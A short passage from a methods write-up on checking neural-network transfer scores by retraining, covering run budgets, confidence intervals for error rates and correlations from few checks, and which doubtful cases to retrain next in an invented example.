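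With one seed, these checks take 24 transfer runs and up to 24 selffer runs. At two hours per run, that is up to about 96 hours. Retraining every case once, with controls, would take 196 runs and 392 hours. Checking 60 of the clear cases instead of 12, and still finding no errors, would lower the upper limit for that group from 30 to 5. These intervals understate the uncertainty because many cases share a network, so their errors aren't independent.

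A correlation from a few checks is just as uncertain. With ten independent checks, a Spearman correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

The last stage is to retrain every case where a mistake would change a decision or a main conclusion, whatever its score. In the invented example, the scores were wrong in half of the doubtful cases checked, which is no better than chance, so the other 36 doubtful cases would be the next to retrain. Cases close to the 2-point threshold need retraining with several seeds, and preferably on several samples of the target data, before anyone treats a disagreement with the score as an error in the score.
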